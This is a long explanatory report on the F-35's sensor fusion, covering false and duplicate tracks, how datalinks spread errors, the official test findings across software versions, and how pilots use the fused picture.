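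Such "ghosts" become a bigger problem as the number of targets grows. With ten targets and two sensors, there are 100 possible pairs of lines and only ten are right, although many of the wrong pairs would cross in implausible places or not at all. According to *Passive Multi-Target Tracking Using the Adaptive Birth Intensity PHD Filter* (2019), methods for matching the lines generally scale poorly with the number of targets, especially amid clutter and false alarms. A third F-35 in a different place would help, because three lines rarely cross at a ghost. Measuring the vertical angle would also help, because lines to two aircraft at different heights usually miss each other. The F-35's electronic warfare system measures only the horizontal angle, so other sensors are needed to rule out ghosts in this way.

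Software that keeps testing a ghost can also detect it by its movement. *Probabilistic Data Association-Feedback Particle Filter for Multiple Target Tracking Applications* (2014) compared two tracking methods in a simulation with two targets and two direction-only sensors. Both methods worked when their tracks started at the real targets. When the tracks started at the ghost's position, only one method recovered, after a short time.

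### Clutter, silent radars and gaps in the library

Some false tracks begin with a real but irrelevant object. *Data Fusion Processing for the Multi-Spectral Sensor Surveillance System (M4S)*, by Barker, Mori and colleagues, describes a 1990s design for an aircraft that searches for ground targets. Its illustration includes a rock that shows up as a hot spot in infrared and a swaying tree that the radar detects as a moving object. For planning, the paper assumes that the radar will produce up to 90 tracks a minute and that 1 per cent will be false, which at the maximum rate is almost one false track a minute.

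Random noise can also cause false detections. The detector in the F-35's targeting camera has 1,024 by 1,024 elements, or just over a million. If software checked every element and made only one mistake in a million, it would still produce about one false detection per image. Trackers usually wait for several detections in a consistent pattern before they start a track. This filters out most random noise but delays real tracks slightly, and it doesn't remove lasting heat sources such as a warm rock. Business Insider's *The F-35's onboard software system is having even more problems* quotes the Pentagon test office's 2014 report of false alarms and false tracks from the F-35's infrared Distributed Aperture System.

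A second type of sensor can help weed these out. AGARD's *Multi-Sensor Multi-Target Data Fusion, Tracking and Identification Techniques* (1996), the NATO handbook with Noonan's chapter, points out that anything the radar detects moving at high speed should also have an infrared signature. If the infrared sensor finds none, the radar detection may be a false alarm or an enemy countermeasure. But the target may also be beyond that sensor's range. Barker and colleagues assumed a range of 75 nautical miles for their radar in its moving-target mode and 10 for their infrared sensor.

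Radars that switch on and off cause another kind of error. When an aircraft's radar goes silent, the software has to predict the aircraft's position, and at 500 knots the aircraft can be 15 kilometres away after a minute. If the software keeps the old track, the symbol may drift away from the aircraft and become a false track. When the radar comes back on, the new report may be too far from the prediction to match, and the map will show two aircraft. If the software deletes the track quickly, a real threat disappears from the map. Defense Update's *Missing Links in the Kill Chain* (2017) reports that testers saw related problems with ground radars, including several false tracks from one emitter and tracks that pilots could not recall once they had timed out.

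A gap in the mission data file is more likely to give a real object the wrong identity than to create a false track. The National Interest's *The F-35 Program Continues to Stumble* notes that the signals of missile-guiding radars often resemble those of harmless ones, including civilian air traffic control and weather radars. But a gap can also produce an extra track. Many radars change their signal when they switch from searching to tracking, and if the file lists only one of the signals, the software may attribute the other to a second radar. Barker and colleagues' design also used tables of which features can occur together on one type of target. An error in such a table could prevent the system from combining two accurate reports of the same target. Lockheed Martin has not said whether the F-35 uses its mission data file in this way.

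Fusion cannot make up for bad inputs, according to Mitchell and Schuck of Lockheed Martin, who take this rule from an earlier paper on the field's "dirty secrets." They add that engineers have to tune each fusion system to particular sensors and targets. A system tuned to a fifth-generation fighter's own sensors and air targets may work extremely well on those, but poorly or not at all on other data. Identification is still a problem for the F-35. In *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI-Trained Fix For F-35 Combat ID*, Trimble reports that the challenge in the company's recent flight test of an AI model was a confusing set of signals.

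### How datalinks spread errors

Datalinks allow one aircraft's data to correct another's, but they also pass on mistakes. Suppose an F-35's infrared cameras create a false track from a warm patch of cloud, and the F-35 sends it to a ship over Link 16. The ship's sensors detect nothing there, but its computer adds the track to its picture and broadcasts it. The F-35 now receives a report of an aircraft where it already shows one. Unless its software recognises the report as its own data, the false track will appear to have independent confirmation. A pilot who checks the track's sources might find the datalink listed next to the infrared sensor.

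Liggins and colleagues call this "rumor propagation". In their example, one observer tells two others about a sighting and expresses medium confidence in it. Both pass the report on to a fourth, who hears it twice and becomes highly confident.

The same thing can happen with a track's position, as in the earlier example of a wingman sending an F-35's own estimate back to it. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which combining two exact copies of an estimate halves the variance. A standard deviation of 50 metres would then become 35.

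This overconfidence can cause duplicates. If a track has a stated standard deviation of 50 metres, the software accepts a new report of the same quality up to 139 metres away. If double counting reduces the stated standard deviation to 35 metres, the limit falls to 120 metres. But the track's real error has not changed, so the software will reject about 9 per cent of true matches instead of 5.

Double counting can also make the software too confident about an aircraft's identity. In the earlier invented example, one radar clue raised the probability that an aircraft was hostile from 50 to 80 per cent. If the same clue returns over a datalink and the software counts it again, the probability rises to 94 per cent. A rules-of-engagement assistant set to require 90 per cent would then accept the aircraft as hostile on the basis of a single clue.

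The F-35's rule of sharing only first-hand data does not control what a ship or an older aircraft sends back. The F-35s' own errors can also still be related. Bar-Shalom warned that two trackers may mispredict the same turn, and *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026), a paper on drones, lists further causes, including shared starting assumptions. F-35s on one mission presumably also carry the same mission data file. If a radar is missing from that file, all four aircraft in a formation could make the same mistake, so their agreement would be little evidence that they were right.

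According to Aviation Today (2018), Frey said that tests of firing missiles "blind", using target data from other aircraft, had succeeded. This suggests that shared tracks can be accurate enough to attack, but it also means that a pilot could fire at an erroneous track when none of the aircraft's own sensors had detected a target.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to share only new, independent evidence. In Barker and colleagues' design, each sensor sends short sections of track whose errors are statistically independent. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends a related method, in which each robot sends the difference between its predicted and actual measurements. Sending every measurement would give the receiver more information, but Cormack points out that measurements usually far outnumber tracks and can overload the network.

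Another remedy is to keep a record of where data came from. Liggins and colleagues draw a graph of every observation and message, find the information that two estimates share, and remove one copy of it. For a single stationary quantity with bell-curve errors, the rule is

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² − 1/σ₀²

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two estimates and σ₀ is that of the information they share. For two copies of a 50-metre estimate, all three are 50, and so is the result. The difficulty is keeping the record. When estimates travel in loops between many aircraft, working out what two of them share becomes complicated, and the messages may have to include their own history.

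Covariance intersection avoids the need for a record. It combines two estimates without assuming that their errors are independent:

1/σ² = w/σ₁² + (1 − w)/σ₂²

The software chooses the weight w, between 0 and 1, to keep the final uncertainty small. For the two 50-metre estimates, the final uncertainty is 50 metres whatever the weight. That is correct if the estimates are copies, but if they are independent, it wastes information, because the uncertainty should be 35 metres. A larger stated uncertainty also makes the association test accept wider gaps, which brings back some of the risk of a wrong merge.

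Covariance intersection cannot correct a bad match, because the software has to decide that two tracks belong together before combining them. It also relies on each aircraft reporting its uncertainty accurately, so it would not have fixed the 250-metre misalignment. *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024) describes the theory as mature for cases where nothing is known about how the errors are related, but still being developed for cases where something is known. In a formation of F-35s, something usually would be known. Lockheed Martin has not said whether the aircraft uses covariance intersection.

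*Principles of Robot Autonomy* also recommends comparing the stated uncertainty with the actual errors. In one dimension, the test value for true matches should average about 1, but with the 250-metre misalignment it would average about 13.5. A persistent excess like that shows that something is wrong, but not whether the cause is a clock, a sensor or double counting.

### Why MADL made the problem harder

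Lemons and colleagues, engineers at Lockheed Martin, write that the amount and fidelity of the data arriving over MADL were "one of the largest challenges for the fusion design". The software had to ensure that the tracks on the display were real and not duplicates, and the last few versions produced during the F-35's main development phase concentrated on reducing display clutter. This is good evidence that the problem was serious, because a manufacturer has little reason to invent it. The engineers do not say how many duplicates there were or how many remained.

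One aircraft can appear as two partly because there are so many tracks to match. If four F-35s each track the same 20 aircraft, each receives 60 tracks from its wingmen, all of which should match its own. A test that rejects 5 per cent of true matches would reject about three of the 60, even with perfect alignment and accurate uncertainty estimates.

Fidelity may have been a problem because more precise tracks require the aircraft to be aligned more accurately, although Lemons and colleagues do not give a reason. If both tracks in the misalignment example had a standard deviation of 200 metres instead of 50, the association test value would be 0.78 and the software would merge them. At 50 metres, the same alignment error makes one target look like two.

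The F-35's test pilots saw more than one symbol for some targets. Grams Luftfartsblogg's *Patching The F-35’s Data Fusion Gap* (2015), a repost of an Aviation Week article, describes a software patch that changed about 900 lines of code to give every pilot in a formation the same picture. The testers were also looking for the right amount of data to accept from other aircraft, which Lieutenant Colonel Andrew Allen, who directed the F-35 test force at Edwards Air Force Base, called the "sweet spot." Accepting less data would reduce duplicates, but a pilot could then miss an aircraft that only a wingman's sensors had detected.

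## What have official tests found about the fused picture?

The Pentagon's test office reported to Congress on the F-35 every year while engineers worked on the aircraft's duplicate and false tracks. These reports are the most independent public evidence about the fused picture. They are most specific about software from 2015 and 2016, which the programme has since replaced. Even for that software, they describe the faults with words such as "often" and give no rates.

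Each report covers a US fiscal year, which runs from October to September. Some findings come from developmental testing, in which the programme looks for faults while it is still changing the software, and others from operational testing, in which service pilots fly realistic missions to see how the aircraft would do in combat. Every finding applies to a particular software version.

| Software | Purpose | Milestone |
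|---|---|---|
| Block 2B | First version for combat, with limited functions | Marine Corps declared its F-35Bs ready in July 2015 |
| Block 3i | Much the same functions on newer computers | Air Force declared its F-35As ready in August 2016 |
| Block 3F | All the functions planned for the main development phase | First Air Force delivery in September 2017 |
| 30 series | Fixes and additions for the same computers | Version 30R07 reached the services in May 2022 |
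| 40 series | Software for the Technology Refresh 3 computers | No combat-ready aircraft in the US services by September 2025 |

### Block 2B: faults within and between aircraft

Early tests of Block 2B found faults in fusion, the radar, the electronic warfare system and the infrared cameras, according to a test office passage quoted in POGO's *Comments on F-35 Testing*. POGO, the Project On Government Oversight, is a Washington watchdog group critical of the programme. Business Insider quoted the office's 2014 report as describing false alarms and false tracks from the cameras.

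The programme also cut tests to save time. According to DOT&E, in fiscal 2014 the programme merged the test plans for earlier software with the plan for Block 2B and eliminated about 840 test points, each a planned check of one function under set conditions. This removed about four months of testing.

In late 2014 and early 2015, testers flew what was meant to be the final version of Block 2B. It still had trouble combining information, both from one aircraft's sensors and from several aircraft in a formation. The programme then produced a special build to correct this, and three test aircraft flew it 17 times in March 2015. DOT&E's fiscal 2015 chapter, *F-35 JSF*, reports some improvement, but the software still had trouble telling ground targets from clutter. This build may have contained the 900-line patch that testers described that year.

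The programme decided not to release the special build. It gave the services the earlier version and put off the corrections until Blocks 3i and 3F, because more work on Block 2B would have tied up the laboratories and test aircraft that those versions needed. The first squadron to declare itself ready for combat therefore did so with known fusion faults. DOT&E warned that faults in fusion, electronic warfare and weapons together produced "ambiguous threat displays". In combat, the aircraft would need outside controllers to help it avoid threats and find targets.

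The Air Force insisted that Block 3i include fixes for five faults that the Marine Corps had accepted in Block 2B. All five affected the information pilots received in the cockpit about weapon targeting, radar tracking, the status of the fused data, and the health of the radar and main processors. Pilots need this information to judge the fused picture, because a track can look normal for a while after a failing radar has stopped supplying data for it.

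Weapons tests also indicated how well the whole system worked. By the end of 2015, the programme had completed twelve tests in which a Block 2B aircraft had to find, identify and hit a target. In eleven, the test controllers had to intervene to get round faults in the aircraft. In three of those eleven, and in the twelfth, the programme changed the scenario, for example by altering the spacing of the targets or restricting their manoeuvres. Wider spacing would make data association easier, but the office did not say which fault led to each change, and radar or weapons problems could also explain them.

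### Block 3i: split, false and missing tracks

Block 3i was supposed to be a simple move of the existing software onto faster processors. But the programme made the move before fixing the faults in Block 2B, so Block 3i had those faults as well as new ones. Fusion relies mainly on the radar for range, and loses that source whenever the radar drops out. In Block 2B, the radar ran for an average of 32.5 flight hours between faults. In the version of Block 3i that testers flew in the second half of 2015, the average was 4.3 hours.

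The programme went back to Block 3i in early 2016 and released a more stable version that May, but DOT&E's fiscal 2016 chapter, *F-35 JSF*, calls the performance of sensor fusion "still unacceptable". The chapter gives the most detailed public description of the faults. When all the sensors contributed to an aircraft's track, the track often split, or several tracks appeared on the one target. DOT&E calls some of these extra tracks false, but they were duplicates in the sense used here, because a real aircraft was there.

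This finding is damaging because each added sensor should have improved the track, but instead it gave the software another chance to show one aircraft as two. Early in development, testers had switched off some sensors to prevent the duplicates, a workaround the office considered unacceptable in combat. The office did not say whether misalignment, timing, badly estimated uncertainty or something else caused the duplicates.

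The map also had a similar problem with ground threats, often showing several radars when only one was transmitting. Pilots might plan a route around missile sites that did not exist, or attack one of them. An F-35 with Block 3i could carry only two bombs, so a wasted attack would use up half its load.

The map could also omit threats. If a radar stopped transmitting, its track eventually timed out and disappeared, and the pilot could not restore it. Radars that guide missiles typically transmit only now and then, so the software was liable to drop the threats that pilots most needed to remember.

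MADL then carried the errors to the rest of the formation, which DOT&E said multiplied the problems. The link often dropped messages, and some that arrived contained split or false air tracks, or wrong identities and positions for ground targets. Separately, DOT&E found that Block 3i was poor at locating radars and identifying their type. Even with a perfect link, two F-35s could therefore disagree about a missile site because each had located it badly.

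These findings are strong evidence that the faults existed and that testers met them repeatedly, because the office had no stake in selling the aircraft and the Air Force reached a similar conclusion in its own assessment. But "often" might mean once an hour or several times a minute, and the public text does not give the number of aircraft in the sky, the distance between them or how long a duplicate lasted.

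### The Air Force's readiness assessment

Before declaring the F-35A ready for combat, the Air Force held its own assessment at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Between 1 March and 29 April 2016, its pilots flew 72 sorties across 18 mission scenarios. They practised supporting troops on the ground, attacking targets behind the front and attacking air defences. The assessment also drew on a deployment of six F-35As to Idaho.

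The details of the resulting report are not public, but DOT&E called the exercise "brief, but revealing". According to its summary of the findings, unresolved faults in fusion, electronic warfare and weapons still gave pilots ambiguous threat displays and limited their ability to respond. In some cases, pilots needed someone else to supply accurate coordinates for an attack.

The assessment was a limited test of fusion. The aircraft flew four versions of Block 3i during it, and air combat was not one of the three main missions. Split air tracks would probably matter most in air combat, with several fast aircraft close together. The Air Force concluded that the F-35A had the "basic" capabilities it required, and declared the aircraft ready in August. By the end of October, it considered five of what had become seven compulsory fixes complete and a sixth partly complete.

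The Air Force also counted mission software failures, recording 25 "instability occurrences" in 34.1 flight hours, or one every 1.4 hours. The programme office reported a much lower rate for the production version of Block 3i, with 13 "instability events" in 349.5 hours, or one every 26.9 hours.

Much of the gap comes from the definitions. The programme office counts events, and an event is generally the first failure in a chain. The Air Force counts occurrences, which are any failures in the chain that could have affected the mission, including later failures of the same system and failures of its parts. If a radar fault also disabled two other functions, the programme office would count one event and the Air Force could count three occurrences. When the Air Force used the programme office's definition, it saw similar trends. The two sets of flights also differed, so the definitions may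 not explain the whole gap.

Neither figure measures how often the system showed pilots false tracks. The number 25 measures how often pilots lost part of the system. Software can run for hours without failing while it shows two symbols for one aircraft, and a failed sensor may remove tracks without creating any.

### After 2016, the public detail runs out

In June and July 2016, operational test pilots watched test flights of an early version of Block 3F, the software meant to complete the F-35's planned combat capability. They rated its likely usefulness unacceptable in all five kinds of mission they considered, including air combat and attacks on air defences. The services listed 276 faults in combat performance as critical to correct, and the next major version, 3FR6, included attempted fixes for fewer than half of them. The pilots' ratings cover the whole aircraft, and the published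 account does not separate out the effect of fusion.

By late October 2017, the programme had reached its 31st version of Block 3F. DOT&E's fiscal 2017 chapter, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, counts 263 unresolved high-priority performance faults. Its assessment of the mission software does not discuss fusion, though the previous year's did. The programme may have fixed the worst fusion faults, or DOT&E may have moved the subject into classified reports.

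Block 3F was the final software of the main development phase, and Lockheed Martin's engineers aimed its last builds at reducing display clutter. The timing fits the test office's 2016 findings, and 31 versions very likely brought some improvement. But neither the engineers nor the office has published counts of duplicates from before and after these changes.

The way the programme finished Block 3F also makes the result harder to judge. To save time, testers skipped some of the planned step-by-step tests and went straight to complex missions. If a function seemed to work there, the programme could sign it off. The programme also used data from older software versions to justify deleting tests, but DOT&E objected that this data might no longer represent the current software. The simpler tests would have been especially useful for fusion, because a split track has fewer possible causes in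 a test with one target and two sensors than in a mission with many aircraft.

After the fiscal 2018 report, Lockheed Martin told FlightGlobal that the items in it were "well understood" and that it had either resolved them with the programme office or agreed on how to do so. The statement covers the report as a whole and does not mention fusion. *The U.S. Navy's Version of the F-35 Is Not Ready for Combat*, an article in The National Interest, called the same report "markedly less transparent" than earlier ones.

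In November 2019, the programme still had 873 open faults, 13 of them in Category 1, the most severe. A year later, DOT&E counted 871, with ten in Category 1. Two-thirds of the 2019 faults dated from before the main development phase ended in April 2018. These totals cover everything from mission software to the airframe, so they cannot show whether the fused picture was improving. A single fault could also be a rare nuisance or a problem that appeared on every flight.

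The findings on the mission data files bear directly on the fused picture. A 2014 study for the programme office concluded that the laboratory preparing the files needed 16 to 20 high-quality signal generator channels to imitate a realistic set of enemy radars. In 2019, according to DOT&E, the laboratory increased the number on each of its two test lines from three to eight. This was a large improvement, but the laboratory still could not reproduce a crowded battlefield with several modern missile systems and the background signals around them. It could therefore pass files without testing them in the conditions where signals are easiest to confuse.

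Formal operational testing began in December 2018, after a delay caused partly by a fault that blanked the cockpit displays. During 2019, pilots flew against radar simulators that imitated modern air defences more closely than older test equipment could. The office said the flights gave important insights into the aircraft's capabilities, but it classified the specific results. According to Inside Defense, the Pentagon restricted key performance details in a later annual report as "controlled unclassified information", and POGO then obtained and released the fuller version.

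### The classified report of February 2024

The office sent its full assessment to decision-makers in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production about a month later. POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* says that the armed services committees in Congress had only brief access to the classified version. POGO obtained a heavily redacted copy under the Freedom of Information Act and published it that November. Bloomberg Law's *Declassified F-35 Report Details Reliability and Security Woes* (2024) opened with maintenance delays, inaccurate guns and doubts about cyber defence.

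The redacted version of DOT&E (2024) reveals more about how the office tested the aircraft than about how well the aircraft performed. Pilots completed 89 mission trials in the air and 75 live weapons tests. They also flew 64 trials in the Joint Simulation Environment, a set of realistic cockpits linked to a simulated battle. The simulator runs the aircraft's actual software on commercial computers, so it can test the fusion code against more enemies than a range can provide. However, models generate the sensor reports that the code receives. If the models leave out a small misalignment or a late message, the simulator may never produce the duplicate that a real formation would see.

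The most demanding flight trials used two formations of four F-35s, one clearing the way and one attacking targets on the ground. The office had planned 24 valid trials and accepted 20. Thirteen of those 20 did not go as designed because a shortage of working aircraft left at least one formation with three aircraft or a mixture of versions. A missing aircraft means fewer lines of sight to each target but also fewer reports to match, so it is not obvious whether this would have made the picture better or worse.

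The released pages also describe a flaw that made part of the picture unrealistically good. Testers cannot fire live missiles at pilots, so range computers simulated the missiles. A program called the Fusion Simulation Model calculated whether one of the F-35's sensors could have detected each missile. If so, it put an artificial track on the pilot's display and could trigger the aircraft's defences.

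These artificial tracks were perfectly accurate. The model could generate a radar track of a missile while the radar was on standby, or in a part of the sky that the pilot had told the sensors not to search. DOT&E concluded that missile warnings in the trials were "very probably" much better than they would be in combat, and that this sometimes tilted the outcome in the F-35's favour. Nobody can calculate by how much, because safety rules prevent the live tests needed for comparison. The flaw affected only missile tracks, because the opposing aircraft were real and the F-35s had to track them with their own sensors.

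To measure false tracks, testers need to know what was really there. In the trials against ships, the Navy gave them no record of where the target ships and their escorts were, or of which ship's radar was on at a given moment. Analysts therefore could not compare the F-35s' picture precisely with the real scene or fully explain the errors they saw.

Other trials had better records. The test aircraft carried a pod that stored sensor data, and the ranges tracked the aircraft taking part. The data needed to calculate a false-track rate therefore probably exist, at least for air targets, but no such rate is public. A single figure per flight hour could mislead unless it came with details of which errors were counted and how many aircraft were present. A duplicate that disappears after two seconds is a smaller problem than one that lasts until a pilot fires at it, and an hour in a crowded sky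 offers far more chances for error than an hour with two aircraft.

An annex covers operational tests of two later versions, 30R06 and 30R07, between April 2021 and June 2022. The dates and numbers of trials are public, but the main findings on effectiveness are redacted. The programme never released the preceding version, 30R05, partly because of significant unresolved faults.

### Software testing in 2024 and 2025

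DOT&E's annual report for fiscal 2024, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, explicitly omits the classified report's findings on effectiveness. Neither it nor the fiscal 2025 chapter mentions fusion, but both show how much difficulty the programme had updating the software on which the fused picture depends.

| Version | Builds planned | Builds needed | Planned release | Actual release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
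| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | April 2021 | September 2021 |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | May 2022 | May 2022 |
| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | March 2023 | None by September 2025 |

In February 2024, the operational testers stopped testing 30R08 because of two Category 1 faults and poor stability. They resumed limited tests that October, but spent most of the following year helping the developers find faults. Full operational testing began only in September 2025, at a large exercise called Gray Flag. DOT&E reported that the services therefore received no new combat capability in fiscal 2025. It could not yet judge how effective 30R08 would be.

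During fiscal 2025, the testers wrote 17 fault reports on 30R08, six of them in Category 1. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. The office had seen the same pattern since at least 2019, and blamed it partly on how much the aircraft's hardware, software, weapons and mission data depend on one another. Fusion draws on nearly all of them. The office has not said that an update damaged fusion, but the pattern means that a fix made in 2017 could fail unnoticed in a later version unless someone tests it again.

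The newest hardware, Technology Refresh 3, had even less testing. By the end of September 2025, aircraft with it had been arriving for more than a year, but none had gone through dedicated operational tests. To make the new computers stable enough for delivery, the programme had switched off some combat functions that older aircraft already had. The office judged the latest software, 40R02, unsuitable for operational testing and expected to start testing with the next version, 40R03. It also doubted that there would be enough suitable test aircraft. A mission usually needs eight, and because some are always under repair, the programme has to prepare twelve.

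The operational testers found the latest build of 30R08 more stable than its predecessors. After the fiscal 2024 report, the programme office and Lockheed Martin told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Pentagon Report* that they were making progress. In testimony to the House in the spring of 2024, the F-35 Joint Program Office (2024) called that March "one of the most significant months in F-35 acquisition history" and cited the completed operational test report. The decision to approve full production shows that senior officials who could read the classified findings thought the aircraft good enough to keep buying, but it does not show what the testers found about duplicate or false tracks.

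Nearly all American F-35s in service in September 2025 still had the older computers, and the newest software released for them was 30R07. That version had several more years of development than Block 3i, so tracks probably don't split today as they did in 2016. The Pentagon has not made public whether they still split, or how often.

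## How do pilots use the fused picture when it works?

Pilots speak more freely about the fused picture than the Pentagon does, and most are enthusiastic. Nearly all of them work for a service that flies the F-35 or the company that builds it. Their accounts are good evidence of what the job now involves, but weaker evidence of how well they do it.

In Defense.info's *Scott “Shark” McLaren on F-35 Sensor Fusion*, McLaren, who flew the F-16 in combat before becoming an F-35 test pilot, compares how pilots of the two jets would spend an imaginary ten-minute engagement. He uses round numbers, not measurements. The F-16 pilot spends about eight minutes working out who is where, from the displays and by asking over the radio. Each radio exchange interrupts the pilot's mental picture, and even a good pilot may lose some of it. The F-35 pilot has the picture in less than a minute, without talking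 to the rest of the formation, and can spend the other nine minutes on the mission and on helping other forces.

Two British pilots give similar accounts of how the fused picture helps. Squadron Leader Mike, whom the RAF identifies only by first name, compares working in an older cockpit to piecing together a jigsaw. Wing Commander Scott Williams, a former Harrier and Tornado pilot, was teaching British and American students at a US Marine Corps squadron at the time of Hush-Kit's *Interview with a British F-35B Lightning II pilot* (2019). He said the hardest questions in a fight had always been what is out there, what it is doing and what to do about it, and that a pilot who got stuck on them could quickly die. The fused picture helps answer the first two, so the pilot can get to the third sooner.

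The US Navy's air chief, Shoemaker, expected a smaller change. He thought the skills would be "very similar" to those for the F/A-18E/F Super Hornet, a much newer aircraft than the early F-16 (USNI News, 2015).

### What fills the freed time

Pilots spend some of their time choosing what to look at. Jim Beck, a former Tornado pilot who commanded RAF Marham, the base of Britain's F-35s, told BBC Science Focus that the aircraft presents only about 1 per cent of its data to the pilot. Even that can be a lot. Monessa Balzhiser, a Lockheed Martin pilot, told The National Interest that pilots can add or remove friendly aircraft, threats and navigation points, but that the information keeps changing and the result depends on how well the pilot can process it. A pilot who hides distant friendly aircraft while attacking a missile site gets a clearer map, but has to remember to display them again before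 firing at another aircraft.

Pilots also improve the fused picture by choosing where to fly. Venable (2019) interviewed 30 F-35A pilots at Hill Air Force Base in Utah for *The F-35A Fighter Is the Most Dominant and Lethal Multi-Role Weapons System*. John Venable, a former US Air Force fighter pilot, wrote the study for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and used it to argue for faster production. Pilots of older fighters flew side by side, one to three miles apart, so that each could watch the area behind the other. F-35 pilots spread out much farther. One wingman told Venable of losing sight of the other jets on the way into hostile airspace and not seeing them again until they regrouped to go home.

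The wide spacing helps the F-35s locate radars on the ground, because the range is more accurate when their lines of sight cross at a wider angle. For a radar far ahead of two aircraft flying side by side, the range error is roughly

σ_R ≈ √2 × R² × σ_θ / b

where R is the range, b is the distance between the aircraft and σ_θ is the standard deviation of each bearing, in radians. Suppose the radar is 40 nautical miles away and each bearing has an error of half a degree, which is an invented figure. Two F-35s flying two nautical miles apart would have a range error of about ten nautical miles. At ten nautical miles apart, the error would be about two. The software can choose where to point the sensors, but the pilots decide how far apart to carry them.

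The map also helps pilots stay hidden. Around each known threat, it draws a ring showing how close the F-35 can come before the threat can detect and engage it. The computer calculates the ring from the threat's known capabilities and the F-35's own radar signature, which changes as the aircraft turns, so the rings grow and shrink. Venable describes them as "breathing". A pilot can go round a ring or change heading to make it smaller. Near the dense Russian air defences at Kaliningrad, Venable writes, an F-35 close enough to destroy a missile system is almost close enough for the system to fire on it.

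Harrigian and Marosko warn that an aircraft's stealth can deteriorate during a mission, so the pilot has to know when to expect detection. If the computer kept using the signature of an undamaged aircraft, the detection ring would be too small but would look normal. Venable does not say whether the computer allows for such damage.

F-35 pilots also help forces that do not have the same picture. *F-35As Score High Marks in First Red Flag* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2017) describes F-35 pilots using Link 16 to direct F-16s in large mock battles. In Laird's *Major Morten Hanche* (2018), Hanche, Norway's first F-35 pilot, describes practising with frigates and corvettes, with the F-35s supplying target data for the ships' anti-ship missiles. He said the F-35 could be the sensor, the shooter, both, or just a jammer that protects the missiles. Williams said pilots working with older aircraft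 have to understand what those aircraft can and cannot do. An F-16 pilot who receives a track over Link 16 sees less of the evidence behind it than the F-35 pilot who sent it, so the sender may have to judge whether the track is good enough to use.

For ground targets, pilots still interpret some sensor images themselves. The F-35 can locate a missile site from the site's radar signals, but the site may consist of several radars and launchers spread over a wide area. According to Venable, pilots use the F-35's radar to make an image of the ground, then pick out the individual vehicles and divide them among the formation. The image also lets them check the location the computer calculated. Williams said that the basics of supporting troops on the ground had not changed much.

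### Veterans and newcomers

McLaren estimates that training a proficient F-16 pilot, who has to learn to build the picture as well as fly the missions, takes about 24 months. F-35 pilots can spend more of their training on tactics and on working with other forces. Gardiner (2020), in *“You have control, AI has control” the 2030 Flying Instructor*, similarly says that as automation takes over much of the handling, pilots have more capacity for the growing amount of information. Gardiner works for Thales, which sells military training systems.

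Because the F-35 has only one seat, an instructor cannot sit behind the student and take over. Williams told the RAF that this makes the simulator crucial. But the pilots Venable interviewed in 2018 said that the simulator's picture was too good. Its tracks never split, its radar images of the ground were always sharp, and pilots in up to four linked simulators all saw the same thing. Its software was often two versions behind the aircraft's, and most of the pilots complained that training with such outdated threat libraries could make them less effective in combat. Of the 30 pilots, one said that simulator time could replace flying, three said it could for some things, and 26 said it could not.

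On training ranges, most of the "enemy" radars are imitations. The F-35 identifies them as such and doesn't draw threat rings around them, so pilots get less practice using the rings than they would if the radars were real.

Nine of the 30 pilots had never flown another fighter. Such newcomers have impressed senior officers. General Jon Davis, then head of Marine Corps aviation, described one at a House Armed Services Committee hearing (*Military Services Fifth-Generation Tactical Aircraft Challenges and F-35 Joint Strike Fighter Program*, 2017). Four F-35Bs and four other aircraft fought 20 opponents in a mock battle, and the F-35s scored most of the kills. A pilot who stood out in the debriefing turned out to be a student on a graduation exercise. Davis said that new F-35 pilots were performing like Marines with three or four years' experience.

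In *Hill Airmen, F-35 a lethal combo at Red Flag*, an article from the base's public affairs office, Garbarino tells a similar story about a 2019 exercise. Colonel Joshua Wood's wingman, who had flown only seven or eight times since training, radioed a pilot with 3,000 hours in an older fighter and said to turn around because there was a threat ahead and "you're about to die". But the opposing side was jamming many of the older aircraft, so the veteran may have had very little information. The story is good evidence that the newcomer had better information, but it doesn't show that the two would have performed equally well with the same information.

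These stories are also harder to interpret because the first new F-35 pilots might have done well in any fighter. Venable reports that the Air Force had hand-picked the flight-school graduates it sent to the F-35 and expected their overall quality to fall as the fleet grew.

The Air Force still officially required 500 hours in the F-35 before a pilot straight from flight school counted as experienced, and 300 hours for a pilot already experienced in another fighter. A new F-35 pilot had just over 100 hours after qualifying with a squadron. At the 2018 average of about 130 hours a year, reaching 500 would take roughly another three years.

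No published study has measured whether pilots who started on the F-35 can interpret raw sensor data as well as those who came from older fighters. There is reason to expect a gap, at least for air targets, because former F-16 pilots have years of practice at it, while newcomers have mostly seen finished tracks. Both groups still practise reading radar images of the ground, so the gap may be smaller there. The veterans' skill may also fade once they stop using it.

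Researchers could test this directly by giving both groups the same unfused reports and asking how many aircraft were present and where. They would have to match the pilots for total flying experience, or the veterans might do better for reasons unrelated to reading sensors.

### The 20:1 ratio at Red Flag 17-1

The best-known evidence for the F-35's success comes from Red Flag 17-1, a mock air war at Nellis Air Force Base in January and February 2017. Thirteen F-35As took part. Early reports credited them with 15 simulated kills for every simulated loss. At the House hearing, General Jerry Harris of the Air Force raised the ratio to 20 to 1, based on 145 kills and seven losses. With so few losses, the ratio is sensitive to chance, and two more would have reduced it to about 16 to 1.

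Pilots gave the fused picture much of the credit for their success at Red Flag. In *F-35A proving its worth at Red Flag combat exercise* (Garbarino), the squadron's commander, Lieutenant Colonel George Watkins, says pilots with years of F-15 and F-16 experience returned amazed at how much they had known. They could tell who was who, who was in danger and where to go next.

But stealth could explain much of the result. Lieutenant Colonel Tyler Lewis, who commanded an opposing squadron, told Breaking Defense that he often had no idea he was about to die until someone declared him dead. Hill Air Force Base's *F-35A continues fifth-generation tradition of air superiority against legacy aircraft* describes another exercise, in which an F-16 pilot named Van Roo said his side could find the F-35s only by eye, and by then the F-35s had already "killed" them. Such opponents would be at a severe disadvantage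 even if the F-35 pilot had to combine the sensor reports by hand.

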